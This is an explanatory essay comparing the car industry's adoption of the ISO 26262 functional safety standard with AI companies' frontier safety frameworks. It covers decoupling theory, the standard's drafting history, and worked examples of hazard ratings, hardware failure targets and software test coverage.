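# How the car industry adopted ISO 26262, and what that predicts for AI companies' safety frameworks

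## Two kinds of safety rules, and how to tell practice from paperwork

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Functional safety means protection from harm caused by malfunctioning electrical, electronic or software systems, such as an airbag that fires on a clear road or power steering that cuts out in a bend. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published the first edition in November 2011. The second edition, published in December 2018, added requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles, and ISO has since marked it for revision. The standard covers a system's whole life, from development to decommissioning, and bases the amount of safety work on a rating of each danger. Adoption is voluntary. In 2012 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described the draft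 as a guide for carmakers and suppliers who would continue to devise and follow their own processes.

Frontier AI safety frameworks are newer and looser than ISO 26262. A framework is an AI company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Most set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, whereas ISO 26262 is a single text that competitors negotiated. Some governments have begun to require such documents.

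The car and AI industries each wrote safety rules largely for themselves, about dangers that outsiders find hard to see. The car standard has had fifteen years to become either daily engineering practice or paperwork, while the AI frameworks have had about three. If the causes of the car industry's result can be identified, it makes sense to look for them in AI.

### The chain of companies behind a car

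A carmaker, or original equipment manufacturer (OEM), designs and sells the vehicle but buys complete systems such as brakes or steering from tier 1 suppliers. These suppliers buy parts and software from tier 2 suppliers, who have their own suppliers, down to chipmakers. With trucks, the chain can continue past the manufacturer. The vocabulary volume of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) has an entry for the "body builder", a company that mounts equipment such as a cement mixer or a snow blade on another company's chassis.

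A lot of software passes along this chain. By 2009 a typical car had over 100 microprocessors and about 100 million lines of code, according to *Request for Comment on Automotive Electronic Control Systems Safety and Security* (2014), from the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A design error in a chip can therefore cause a brake failure in a car whose maker has never met the chip's designers. ISO 26262 includes requirements for relations between customers and suppliers for this reason. In practice, each company in the chain has to rely on documents about work it did not watch, so the documents serve a real purpose, but they are also the easiest thing to fake or to produce without thinking.

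### Process standards, performance tests and certificates

NHTSA classes ISO 26262 as a process standard, which specifies how a company must develop and document a product. A performance test instead sets a result the product must reach. In a crash test, instruments record what happens to a dummy when the car hits a barrier, so nobody needs to know how the engineers worked. NHTSA publishes star ratings from such tests for car buyers. It also enforces the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and manufacturers must certify that their vehicles meet these standards before selling them in the United States.

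Software is hard to assess by testing the finished product. NHTSA's notice repeats a National Academies finding that the growing amount of complex software in cars cannot be tested exhaustively, and adds that programming errors and electromagnetic disturbances may leave no physical trace. If inspectors can't learn enough from the finished product, the next best evidence is how people built it. Calling ISO 26262 a "process standard" is still a simplification. ISO describes some of the requirements as technical ones that build safety into a product, and others as process requirements that demonstrate an organisation's capability. The 2018 edition also updated numerical targets for hardware.

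Three words for checking need separating, since people in the industry and outside it use them loosely. An audit, in ISO's definition, examines a process against the objectives of that process. An assessment examines whether a characteristic of the system achieves the objectives of the standard. So an auditor can find that a brake team held every review on schedule, while an assessor looking at the same project concludes that the brake is not safe enough. (ISO also defines a narrower check, the confirmation review, which asks whether a particular work product, such as a hazard analysis, offers sufficient and convincing evidence of its contribution to safety.)

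A certificate is a statement, usually from a separate body that charges for it, that a product or an organisation's process meets a standard within a stated scope. A certificate for a microcontroller is therefore no evidence that the steering system around it is safe. ISO 26262's vocabulary defines audit and assessment but has no entry for "certificate". American law uses "certify" differently, to mean the manufacturer's own declaration, with no outside body involved.

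### Why organisations adopt rules they do not follow

Sociologists have long described how an organisation's work can differ from its rules. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its blueprint of departments, policies and programmes, from what its people do all day. They argued that much of this structure exists because society regards it as proper, and not, as the usual theory held, because it coordinates work efficiently. An organisation that adopts the approved structure gains legitimacy and resources, and is more likely to survive, whether or not the structure improves the work. Meyer and Rowan called such structures myths and their adoption ceremonial. They also noted that using accepted techniques displays responsibility and helps to ward off claims of negligence, a legal benefit relevant to any safety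 standard.

Ceremonial rules often fit the actual work badly. An organisation that enforced them strictly would disrupt its work, and one that inspected itself closely would create a public record of its failures. Meyer and Rowan predicted that organisations would avoid both by decoupling, which means letting daily activity diverge from the formal structure. Managers delegate to professionals and do not check their work too closely. Goals turn into categories, so hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Inspection continues as a ritual, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. People who believe in the structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things work. Companies in the same field therefore tend to have similar formal structures but may differ widely in practice, which is a problem for anyone who studies an industry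 through its documents.

Meyer and Rowan placed organisations on a continuum, from those whose output others can judge to those that depend on others' confidence, and put large carmakers nearer the first end than schools. Customers and governments can inspect each car and even discredit it in law, which is much harder to do to a high school graduate. Meyer and Rowan put research and development units on the other side, among organisations with ambiguous methods and outputs that are hard to appraise. Car safety rules may therefore be more likely than an AI laboratory's to reflect real practice, but the contrast is limited because customers cannot inspect the part of the car that ISO 26262 governs. Meyer and Rowan also warned that an organisation's place on the continuum can change, since societies redefine what counts as a good product and who may examine it.

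Audits do not necessarily close the gap between practice and paperwork. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power argues that auditors can seldom examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it, and the organisation learns to make itself auditable. People outside feel reassured, but may know little more than before. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) answers critics of this thesis with a model of how an audit trail shapes the organisation that produces it. On that account, paperwork has effects even when it does not reflect practice, though they may not be the intended ones.

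The gap that Meyer and Rowan described is policy-practice decoupling, in which an organisation formally adopts a rule but does not follow it in daily work. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that scholars were so used to looking for this gap that they missed a more common and more consequential one. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation follows the rule, but the rule does little for the goal it was meant to serve. Bromley and Powell expected this where the link between means and ends is unclear, and listed its symptoms as increasingly complex internal structures, endless reform and resources diverted from the core goal.

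Suppose a tier 1 supplier's procedures require a hazard analysis before design begins, but the team writes it afterwards, working backwards from the finished steering unit, so that the file is complete when the assessor arrives. This would be policy-practice decoupling, and so would an AI company promising in its framework to test for dangerous abilities before every release, then running the tests a week after release to meet a launch date.

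Now suppose the supplier does everything in the right order and links every safety requirement to a test that the unit passes, but nobody thought to write a requirement for the situation that later causes a crash. This is means-ends decoupling, because the links are complete but the car is no safer in that situation. The AI counterpart is a company that runs every test it promised, on time, but with a method too weak to bring out what the model can do. The result falls below the capability threshold, so the company complies fully with its framework and still releases a model with a dangerous ability that the tests missed.

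Fixing one of these faults can make the other worse. Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, makes this argument about voluntary sustainability standards, such as the labels on timber and fish. Where outsiders cannot easily see what companies do, the people who run a standard try to prevent cheating with concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives. But rigid rules suit these complicated, varied fields badly and discourage companies from using their own judgement, so stricter compliance can undermine the standard's goal. Wijen's argument is conceptual and does not concern cars, but it gives a reason to doubt proposals to fix box-ticking by adding more requirements.

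### Four tests of substance

Four questions help to sort practice from paperwork, in cars and in AI alike.

1. Does the rule change designs or decisions?
2. Can it stop or delay a release?
3. Does someone check compliance who is able to say no?
4. Does harm fall?

Evidence on designs and decisions requires comparing what a company does under the rule with what it would have done anyway. This is difficult because an industry that writes its own standard tends to write down its existing habits, so a company can comply fully without changing anything. In 2014, NHTSA listed typical concerns about ISO 26262, including that the hardware portions might closely resemble what companies already did, with limited added benefit.

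Delaying a product costs money, so a documented case of a company doing so because of a safety rule is strong evidence that the rule constrains the company. The absence of such cases is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a company that takes the rule seriously from the start may never need to delay a product. A reviewer's title reveals less about their power to refuse approval than who pays them, who can overrule a refusal, and whether any refusal has ever stood.

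These three questions detect policy-practice decoupling, but a rule can pass all three without reducing harm. It may force real changes that address the wrong danger, as in the supplier's case of the missing requirement. Its scope may leave out much of what hurts people. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, but a system can also injure someone while working as its designers specified. Or the rule may take up engineers' time that would have prevented more harm elsewhere. Research on corporate responsibility has run into the same difficulty, and *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges scholars to move from studying whether companies implement their programmes to studying what those programmes do for the environment and society.

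Harm is also the hardest of the four to measure. NHTSA reviewed recall records, owners' complaints and crash databases, and found them useful but limited for ranking the safety problems of vehicle electronics. Even a clear fall in injuries would not show that the standard caused it. As the National Academies pointed out, carmakers already had strong reasons to make electronics dependable before the standard existed, because they faced litigation, warranty claims and lost sales. Measuring harm is even harder for AI frameworks, which mostly concern catastrophes that nobody wants to see even once, so there is no yearly count that could fall.

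### What one case can predict

The car industry's experience with ISO 26262 is a single case, and people interested in AI picked it partly because the standard spread. People write fewer histories of safety standards that companies ignored. One case isn't enough to estimate how likely AI frameworks are to become real practice. That would take many comparable standards and a count of how they turned out. The closest thing to such a count here is the research on sustainability standards that Wijen reviews. Some of those studies found a positive effect, one found a modest effect, and others found none or a negative one.

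A single case can show how causes produce an outcome. If purchasing contracts required suppliers to follow the standard, and suppliers then reorganised their engineering to keep the contracts, we can trace those steps and ask whether AI companies have customers with similar power. This supports conditional predictions. If a major cause of adoption in the car industry is missing from AI, and nothing has replaced it, there is less reason to expect the same result. The second condition matters because a law, a public scandal or an insurer might push AI companies to change as customers pushed car suppliers. The causes in the car industry also acted together, so it is hard to say how much effect any one of them would have had alone.

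## Up to 2011: how carmakers and suppliers came to write ISO 26262

Before ISO 26262, each carmaker chose its own methods for making electronics safe and treated them as trade secrets. Vincelli (2022), in *Functional Safety Standards for Automotive Products*, recalls that sometimes every team working on a new model used its own method to decide whether the car was fit to sell. After an accident, courts had no common standard for judging the design. Vincelli works for the chipmaker Renesas, which helps write such standards, and may therefore be inclined to describe the earlier years as disorderly.

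A National Research Council committee visited four large carmakers and a leading supplier for the Transportation Research Board's *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (Special Report 308, 2012). The committee found that their processes were much alike, even though the companies guarded them from one another.

### Company methods and the first shared guidelines

Nearly everyone used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that came from the military. Engineers from several disciplines list each function of a system, the ways it could fail, the harm that would follow, how anyone would notice, and what in the design prevents or limits the damage. For an electronic throttle, one entry might be a pedal sensor that reports the wrong position. Companies commonly fitted two sensors, so that a mismatch between their readings would expose the fault, and added a "watchdog"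 processor to check the main processor. FMEA is poorly suited to analyzing several faults at once, so companies also used fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work back through the combinations of faults that could cause it.

Carmakers also tested what they bought. A purchasing contract could list hundreds of items for testing, such as resistance to dust, salt spray and vibration, according to *Safety Assurance Processes for Automotive Electronics*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2012 report. Software was harder to test, since suppliers wrote most of it and kept their designs confidential because they competed for the same customers. Carmakers that could not inspect the software often focused mainly on how the supplier had developed it, and sometimes sent auditors to check. They therefore had a use for a standard for development processes before they had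 one of their own.

The industry had begun to share some safety practices. A working group of the VDA, the German car industry's association, agreed on a common safety design for electronic throttles, known as E-Gas. Its software compares the torque the engine delivers with the torque requested by the driver and systems such as cruise control, and limits the engine if the two differ significantly. In Britain, a consortium called the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) published guidelines for vehicle software in 1994. ISO's road vehicle committee reissued them almost unchanged as *Road vehicles — Development guidelines for vehicle based software* (2000). It chose to publish them as a technical report, which is purely informative and needs approval from only a simple majority of the committee's participating members.

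MISRA's better-known product is MISRA C, a set of rules that restricts programmers to a safer part of the C programming language. According to *MISRA Compliance for XEN project* (Ward, 2020), it began when Ford and Land Rover pooled their in-house rules, and the first edition appeared in 1998. David Ward, an engineer at the British consultancy MIRA, later became the United Kingdom's principal expert on the ISO 26262 working group.

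### Why the general standard fitted cars badly

The International Electrotechnical Commission had already published a general standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, in 1998. Other industries, including railways and nuclear power, derived their own versions from it. The standard centers on the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4. According to EEJournal (2009), each level represents a range of probabilities that a safety function will fail when needed. The range is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at SIL 1, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at SIL 4.

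The scheme came from industrial plants, where the safety function is usually a separate piece of equipment. A storage tank has a controller that regulates filling and may have an independent cut-off that stops an overflow. Engineers can give the cut-off its own SIL and leave the controller alone. Ward (2011), in *System safety in hybrid and electric vehicles*, considered this separation perhaps the most significant obstacle to using IEC 61508 in cars. An engine controller produces torque when the driver asks for it, and the hazard is that it produces torque wrongly, so there is often no separate safety function to rate.

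Ward listed other ways in which IEC 61508 did not suit cars. The standard did not provide for development work that a carmaker divides among several layers of suppliers. A plant stays in one place under trained operators, whereas a car goes anywhere, gets little formal maintenance, and has a driver who is part of the control loop but has little or no training in its safety systems. Engineers therefore have to judge how an average driver would react when the steering suddenly feels wrong. There were also few systems for collecting data on incidents that electronics might have caused.

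Mass production added another difficulty. Hills and Gloee pointed out in *Preparing for ISO 26262* that IEC 61508 was aimed at plant built once or in very small numbers, and had no part covering production. A carmaker does its final safety validation before volume production begins, then builds the same design many thousands of times.

Some companies still applied IEC 61508 directly to cars, but each had to come up with its own justification for every departure from the text. Ward described the 1994 MISRA guidelines as an early automotive interpretation of IEC 61508, written while the standard was still in preparation.

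### From a German working group to an international standard

The German car industry took notice of IEC 61508 in 2001, when it became a German standard. Ross recounts in *Funktionale Sicherheit im Automobil* that the VDA and the association of the TÜVs, Germany's technical inspection companies, exchanged public letters about the standard. This led to a working group, AK16, within FAKRA, a standards committee of carmakers and their suppliers. After several years of selling safety controllers for industrial plants, Ross moved to the supplier Continental Teves in 2004 and joined the group.

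The drafters took their models largely from that field. Aviation authorities and the military had written functional safety rules since the early 1960s, but Ross (2016) notes in *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles* that the people who developed IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 did not focus on those rules.

In 2004 the German group outlined a car standard, approached standards committees abroad, and worked out concrete terms with the French. ISO's working group held its first meeting in Berlin from 31 October to 2 November 2005. France and Germany sent the largest delegations, and the other countries included Japan, the United States, Sweden and Britain. Until then the text had circulated as the "FAKRA-Norm", so most countries joined a project whose outline Germany and France had already settled.

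Companies took part through national delegations. Boughton, reporting on the draft, described carmakers, tier 1 suppliers, systems integrators and developers of control systems forming positions nationally and then coordinating them through ISO. Hills and Gloee also listed national research centres. Neither account mentions insurers, consumer groups or safety regulators. In the American delegation, for example, Joseph Miller, chief engineer for system safety at the supplier TRW, led the US advisory group for 12 years and cast the US vote, according to LoveReading's *Joseph Miller*, a bookseller's author page. Joseph D'Ambrosio of General Motors' research laboratories was also a member of the working group. Automotive IQ's *Car safety* credits safety experts at carmakers such as Jaguar Land Rover with significant input.

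*Experience with ISO WD 26262 in Automotive Safety Projects* (2008) describes safety projects that were already applying the working draft and struggled because its requirements kept changing.

ISO released the public draft on 8 July 2009 and opened a five-month consultation. In The Auto Channel's *MIRA Sets Standard for Functional Safety* (2009), Ward urged anyone interested to get a copy and comment. The same statement advertised MIRA's help to customers who needed to apply the standard. Hills and Gloee recommended a software tool from Gloee's employer, a German firm, for searching the draft. Consultants and toolmakers had a commercial interest in a detailed standard from the beginning, but this alone does not show that they made it longer than necessary.

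Hills and Gloee also quoted an expert who expected no formal ratification "in my working life-time". The first edition appeared 28 months later, on 15 November 2011. ISO's rules, restated in *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3*, require approval by at least 75 per cent of the national bodies that vote. The last of the standard's ten parts, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2012), is a guideline to the rest and followed in July 2012.

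### What each side wanted, and what they settled for

The finished text shows what carmakers and suppliers agreed on more clearly than how they bargained over it. But engineers who worked with the drafts wrote down what their companies needed, and much of it ended up in the standard.

Carmakers and suppliers both wanted a single worldwide standard. *Application of ISO 26262 in Distributed Development ISO 26262 in Reality* (2009) describes the aim as a standard wide enough to fit different conditions and tight enough to hinder local interpretations. Those two goals conflict, and much of the standard's text is an attempt to satisfy both. German companies also had a legal reason to want a standard. Daimler said in a 2008 presentation that German law required safe cars to follow the state of the art. An agreed standard gives engineers something to cite when someone asks what the state of the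 art is.

Carmakers also wanted to keep reusing existing parts. Astruc and Becker (2010), one at the supplier Continental and the other at the carmaker PSA Peugeot-Citroën, discussed reuse in *Toward the application of ISO 26262 for real-life embedded mechatronic systems*. They observed that companies seldom develop a car's electronics from scratch, because trusted parts make it easier to meet targets for quality, cost and time. Under the draft standard, a carmaker that puts an existing engine and its controller into a new model has to compare the old use with the new one and repeat only the safety work that the differences affect. Sometimes that means little more than changing some calibration data and checking the result.

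Suppliers develop a chip or a control unit for many customers, often before they know which vehicle it will go into. The drafters provided for this with the "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down assumptions about the eventual system and develops the part to meet them. Whoever later builds the part into a system must check that the assumptions hold for that system. This made the standard workable for a company that sells the same engine controller to several carmakers, but it also made safety depend heavily on a check that a different company performs, perhaps years later.

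The drafters relied less on numerical targets than IEC 61508 had. They replaced SILs with Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which run from A, the least strict, to D. A SIL carries a mandatory failure probability, whereas according to Ward the probability targets for an ASIL are optional. *Review and Assessment of the ISO 26262 Draft Road Vehicle* (2012) counts it as a strength that engineers could now assess a system's risk separately from the failure rates of its components. The change has some justification, since nobody can give a meaningful failure rate for a programming mistake, but it also left outsiders with fewer figures to hold a company to.

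The new scale had no equivalent of SIL 4. ASIL C corresponds roughly to SIL 3 for specification and design but only to SIL 2 for integration and testing. This mismatch looks like a product of negotiation, though Ward does not explain how it arose. The new scale also made it harder to use the same component in cars and in other industries. A motor controller developed to SIL 3 could in theory go into a car or a factory machine, but an ASIL does not translate directly into a SIL.

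The drafters settled other differences by leaving them to each company. Mechanical and hydraulic parts must receive safety requirements if they contribute to a safety goal, but Astruc and Becker noted that carmakers and suppliers decide what those requirements are and how to show that a part meets them. ISO 26262 mentions MISRA C in a note, and its notes are only guidance. The first edition covered passenger cars up to 3.5 tonnes, which postponed the question of trucks.

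Another disagreement was over what to call the products. EEJournal reported, from a discussion among safety specialists at the University of York, that some carmakers were reluctant to use the term "safety system" and preferred "driver assistance", which leaves responsibility with the driver. The evidence is second-hand, but the motive is plausible.

### Approval before sale, and the maker's own word

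European and American carmakers came to the working group from different legal systems. In the European Union, a national authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it, a process called type approval. The EU's 2007 framework directive listed more than 50 topics for approval of a whole car, with third-party testing and inspection of production arrangements. Once a prototype passes, the maker can build and sell that type without further tests on each vehicle. Japan also requires some safety assurance processes as part of certification.

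In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which is known as self-certification, and NHTSA tests a random selection of vehicles already on the market. The National Academies' *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Vehicle Safety Programs* explains that the standards set minimum performance and leave the design to the maker. NHTSA does not prescribe how engineers should analyse or test a system during development.

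The throttle rule shows what this meant for electronics. Since 1972 an American car's throttle has had to return to idle when the driver releases the pedal or when the connection between pedal and throttle breaks. The rule was written with springs and cables in mind. By 1995 manufacturers were asking so often how it applied to electronic throttles that NHTSA considered rewriting it. At a workshop in 1997, the trade associations of car and truck makers replied that no safety-related development justified applying the rule to electronic controls. NHTSA proposed new tests in 2002, withdrew the proposal in 2004 to do more research, and was considering an update again in 2011. The United States therefore had no rule written for electronic throttles at any point in the six years the ISO group worked.

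The National Academies committee thought that government review helped to explain why Europe had more such industry guidance. A company that must satisfy an authority before it can sell its products benefits from an agreed way of presenting its evidence. This explanation fits the French and German lead, but type approval did not make ISO 26262 compulsory. UN Regulations 13 and 79, on brakes and steering, require a maker to show the approval authority, at a high level, that complex electronics are functionally safe. Ward (2016) pointed out in *a public beta phase*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that neither regulation requires ISO 26262, although some authorities might ask for it. On the American side, D'Ambrosio introduced ISO 26262 in *Automotive System Safety Engineering Practitioner Knowledge* as "a standard, not a regulation".

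### What the National Research Council could tell in 2012

NHTSA had asked for Special Report 308 in 2010, after drivers complained that Toyotas were accelerating on their own. The committee had 16 members, from universities, consultancies, an insurers' safety institute and elsewhere. It finished its chapter on the industry while countries were still voting on the final draft of ISO 26262, so its judgement is a forecast, even though the report is dated 2012.

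Many carmakers and suppliers, including some that met the committee, said they intended to follow the standard. The committee did not know whether all the companies selling in the United States would follow it, fully or partly. It also could not tell whether the standard would deserve the confidence that regulators and the public might place in it. The committee wrote that the standard's effect on industry practice and safety "cannot be assessed at this time".

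That caution was reasonable given the evidence. Seventeen carmakers sold an appreciable number of cars in North America, but the committee had visited only four carmakers and one supplier. Large companies that agree to host a safety committee are unlikely to be the worst in the industry. Even so, the committee could not establish to what extent carmakers used effective software engineering practices, or which techniques they generally used to validate finished systems. Much of what it knew about ISO 26262 came from briefings by Miller, who had helped write the standard.

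Miller told the committee that even companies already doing much of the required safety work would have trouble, because the standard affected how they were organised and called for new documents. Supporters hoped the transition would at least push companies to examine old habits and ask what each contributed to safety. The manufacturers acknowledged that even strictly following a development process cannot guarantee safe software.

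## What the 2011 standard asks engineers to do

The first edition of ISO 26262 divides the work on a car's electronics into stages, and each stage produces documents that the next one needs. Part 3 covers the concept, Part 4 the complete system, Parts 5 and 6 its hardware and software, and Part 7 production and operation. The remaining parts cover vocabulary, safety management and supporting tasks such as change control.

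An electronic throttle is a convenient example to follow through these stages. The driver's foot moves a sensor instead of a cable, and software sets how much torque the engine or motor delivers. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2019) works through the concept stage for three types of hybrid car. The study comes from the Volpe Center, a US Department of Transportation research centre that assists NHTSA. The throttle is generic and the requirements are illustrations, not rules, but a public analysis is useful because carmakers keep their own private.

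### From the pedal to a list of hazards

Engineers begin with the item definition, which describes what the system does and where its boundary lies. Becker and colleagues left the petrol engine out of the system in a series hybrid, where it only generates electricity for the motor that drives the wheels, but included it in a parallel hybrid, where it also drives the wheels. They assumed that neighbouring systems, such as the brakes, were working correctly. The boundary determines which engineers investigate which faults. For example, a faulty wheel speed sensor can make the throttle respond incorrectly, but the brake engineers have to find out why the sensor failed.

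The next step is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). The team took each function of the throttle and asked what would happen if the car did it too much, too little, in the wrong direction or not at all. For the series hybrid, the team found 139 possible malfunctions across 20 functions. Many of these have the same effect on the road, and the team identified eight hazards across all three types of hybrid, including uncontrolled propulsion, loss of power, movement in the wrong direction and electric shock.

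How dangerous a malfunction is depends on the situation. A car that surges forward in an empty car park may only frighten its driver. The team therefore described 77 operational situations, most of them combinations of speed, traffic, visibility, road surface and similar conditions, and rated each hazard in the situations that applied to it.

### How three estimates become one rating

Engineers rate a hazard in each situation on three scales. Severity is how badly people would be hurt in the crash. Exposure is how often the car is in that situation, not how often the part fails. Controllability is how well the driver or other people nearby could avoid the harm.

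| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple: at least 99% of people can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low: under 1% of driving time | Normal: at least 90% can |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium: 1% to 10% | Difficult or impossible: fewer than 90% can |
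| 4 | (no such class) | High: over 10% | (no such class) |

The percentages come from an annex that is only guidance. Each scale also has a class 0, used for example when a malfunction would hurt nobody, and a hazard rated 0 on any scale needs no ASIL.

The standard has a table of all 36 combinations, but adding up the class numbers gives the same results. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is QM, meaning ordinary quality management is enough. Only one of the 36 combinations leads to ASIL D, and half of them lead to QM.

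Adding the class numbers makes some sense because one step up in exposure or controllability stands for about ten times the risk, as does one step up in the final rating. Severity has no comparable unit, so giving its steps the same weight is a convention.

For uncontrolled propulsion, one of the situations was a dry motorway with heavy traffic and good visibility, at 100 to 130 km/h. Becker and colleagues rated the severity S3 because the car could hit another vehicle or leave the road, with a more than 10 per cent chance of the most severe injuries. They chose E4 because cars spend over a tenth of their operating time in such conditions, and C3 because a driver who brakes at that speed may still not regain control. The three ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. For a front-wheel-drive car, they thought C2 was more accurate, which would give ASIL C.

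Loss of power above 130 km/h, on a slippery road with heavy traffic and poor visibility, received S3 and C3 but only E2, because few people drive like that for long. The numbers add up to 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. But a hazard takes the worst rating it receives in any situation, and loss of power received ASIL D elsewhere in the analysis. A feature that works only in some situations can get a lower rating. For example, a hill-holder, which stops a car from rolling backwards when the driver releases the brake, operates only at standstill, and the team rated uncontrolled propulsion ASIL B for such features.

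Suppose a second engineer rates uncontrolled propulsion on the same dry motorway. She agrees that people could die, but thinks that heavy traffic at that speed makes up only 8 per cent of driving time and that nine drivers in ten would brake successfully. The classes are now S3, E3 and C2, which total 8 and make the hazard ASIL B. The first engineer rated it ASIL D, although the two competent engineers differ by only one class on two of the three scales.

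The Volpe analysts had such disagreements over two of their eight hazards, insufficient propulsion and insufficient deceleration, and blamed a lack of objective data. NHTSA's crash databases can support a severity rating. Researchers could work out exposure from recordings of everyday driving, although nobody had those statistics ready for use. There were no public statistics for controllability.

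### From a safety goal to a safe state

Each hazard gets a safety goal, a requirement for the whole vehicle that carries the hazard's ASIL. For uncontrolled propulsion, the goal covers acceleration above a certain limit for longer than a certain time. Becker and colleagues did not specify the limit or the time, because both depend on the car.

The functional safety concept then sets out how the car will meet its safety goals. It covers how the system detects a fault, what it does next, how it warns the driver, and which command takes priority when, say, the driver's conflicts with the cruise control's. The most important choice is the safe state, the condition the car should enter after a fault. Zero torque would keep a throttle that opens by itself from accelerating the car, but it could also leave the car without power in the fast lane, which is another ASIL D hazard.

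The team's solution was a graded series of safe states. If one of two redundant pedal sensors fails, the car still obeys the pedal but builds up torque more slowly, and an amber light comes on. If both fail, the car can still move at a limited speed without a pedal signal, and a red light comes on. The car cuts torque to zero only in the worst cases, such as when the controller can no longer govern its own torque command. Some companies allow 200 milliseconds for this cut, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 7 metres. Becker and colleagues concede that some safe states resemble the hazards they are meant to prevent, but say they differ because the car reduces power in a controlled way and tells the driver.

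Engineers break the concept down into requirements for individual parts. The hybrid study produced 171 of these, including 55 for the main powertrain controller. The team derived another 89 with methods from outside this stage of ISO 26262, including a military standard. One of these says that the pedal must move freely when everyday objects lie in the footwell. It has no ASIL because a pedal stuck under a floor mat is not an electronic malfunction, even though the car still accelerates. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Van Eikema Hommes, Becker and Najm, 2018), a parallel study of diesel vehicles, produced five safety goals and 204 requirements.

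### Hardware, where engineers can count failures

The Volpe study ends with the concept phase. In Part 4 of the standard, engineers turn the requirements from that phase into a system design, then divide the work between hardware and software.

Part 5 deals largely with random hardware failures, such as a cracked solder joint or a worn-out chip. It classifies faults by how they affect a safety goal. A single-point fault violates the goal by itself because nothing in the design catches it. A latent fault goes unnoticed and does no harm until something else breaks. For example, if a watchdog processor dies, the car still drives normally, but nothing will intervene if the main processor malfunctions.

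For ASIL D the standard sets three targets:

- The single-point fault metric must be at least 99 per cent. This is the share of the hardware's total failure rate that does not come from faults able to violate the goal by themselves.
- The latent fault metric must be at least 90 per cent. Of the failure rate that remains after removing those faults, no more than a tenth may be latent.
- The overall rate of random failures that violate the safety goal must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one in 100 million hours.

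Suppose the safety-related parts of a throttle controller together fail 500 times in a billion hours. The first target allows 5 of those failures to open the throttle with nothing to stop it. Of the other 495, at most 49 may be latent. The 5 uncaught failures amount to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which leaves some room under the overall limit for cases where two faults coincide.

For ASIL B, the two percentages drop to 90 and 60, and the allowed rate rises to 10⁻⁷ per hour. The standard recommends these three targets but does not require them. Accepting the second engineer's opinion about drivers and traffic would therefore allow ten times as many dangerous failures.

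Even the ASIL D limit allows some failures. If a million cars each run for 400 hours a year, they run for 400 million hours in total. At 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, a fleet that fully meets the target would still have about four failures a year that violate the safety goal. Many of these might end harmlessly because the road is empty or the driver brakes quickly. But the limit applies separately to each of a car's many safety goals.

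Nobody can check such a rate by driving. At the maximum allowed rate, one failure would be expected every 100 million hours, and a thousand test cars running day and night would need more than 11 years to cover that time. Engineers instead calculate the rate from published component failure rates and estimates of how many faults their diagnostics catch. The standard therefore treats the figure as a guide for designing and comparing hardware, not as a forecast, and a company may derive a different target from the record of a similar, trusted design.

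At least one supplier was already doing these calculations, and changing designs because of them, before ISO 26262 was published in 2011. *Electronic Throttle Control* (Mauser and Thurner) describes a study that Siemens Automotive started because its electronic throttle was critical to safety. The study quantified the dangerous failures and led to a proposal to the VDA for a slightly different controller design.

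### Software, where they cannot

A programming mistake is in every copy of the program from the first day and takes effect whenever the inputs reach it, rather than appearing at random or through wear. A year without trouble is little evidence of how a throttle program will handle a combination of inputs that never came up in that year, so there is no sensible equivalent of 10⁻⁸ per hour. The aviation industry has reached the same conclusion. Its guidance on airborne software, DO-178C, does not accept calculations of software reliability as evidence, according to *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016).

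Part 6 of ISO 26262 gives tables of methods instead of a rate. Each row names a method, and each ASIL has a column. Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and a circle means no recommendation for or against. The tables highly recommend an informal walk-through for checking a design at ASIL A, but a formal inspection from ASIL B upwards. A company can use other methods, even in place of highly recommended ones, if it explains why they are adequate.

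The table on test coverage recommends stricter testing at higher ASILs. Many cars, for example, have a brake override, which cuts the throttle if the driver presses both pedals while the car is above a certain speed. The program checks three conditions: brake pressed, accelerator pressed, and speed high enough. Branch coverage, highly recommended from ASIL B, needs only two tests, one in which the override starts and one in which it doesn't. At ASIL D the table also highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself. This takes four tests here. If a programmer had left out the speed check, these four tests would reveal the mistake, which the two branch tests could easily miss.

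The engineers must also justify their trust in software tools, such as the compiler that translates the program.

### Splitting a rating between two parts

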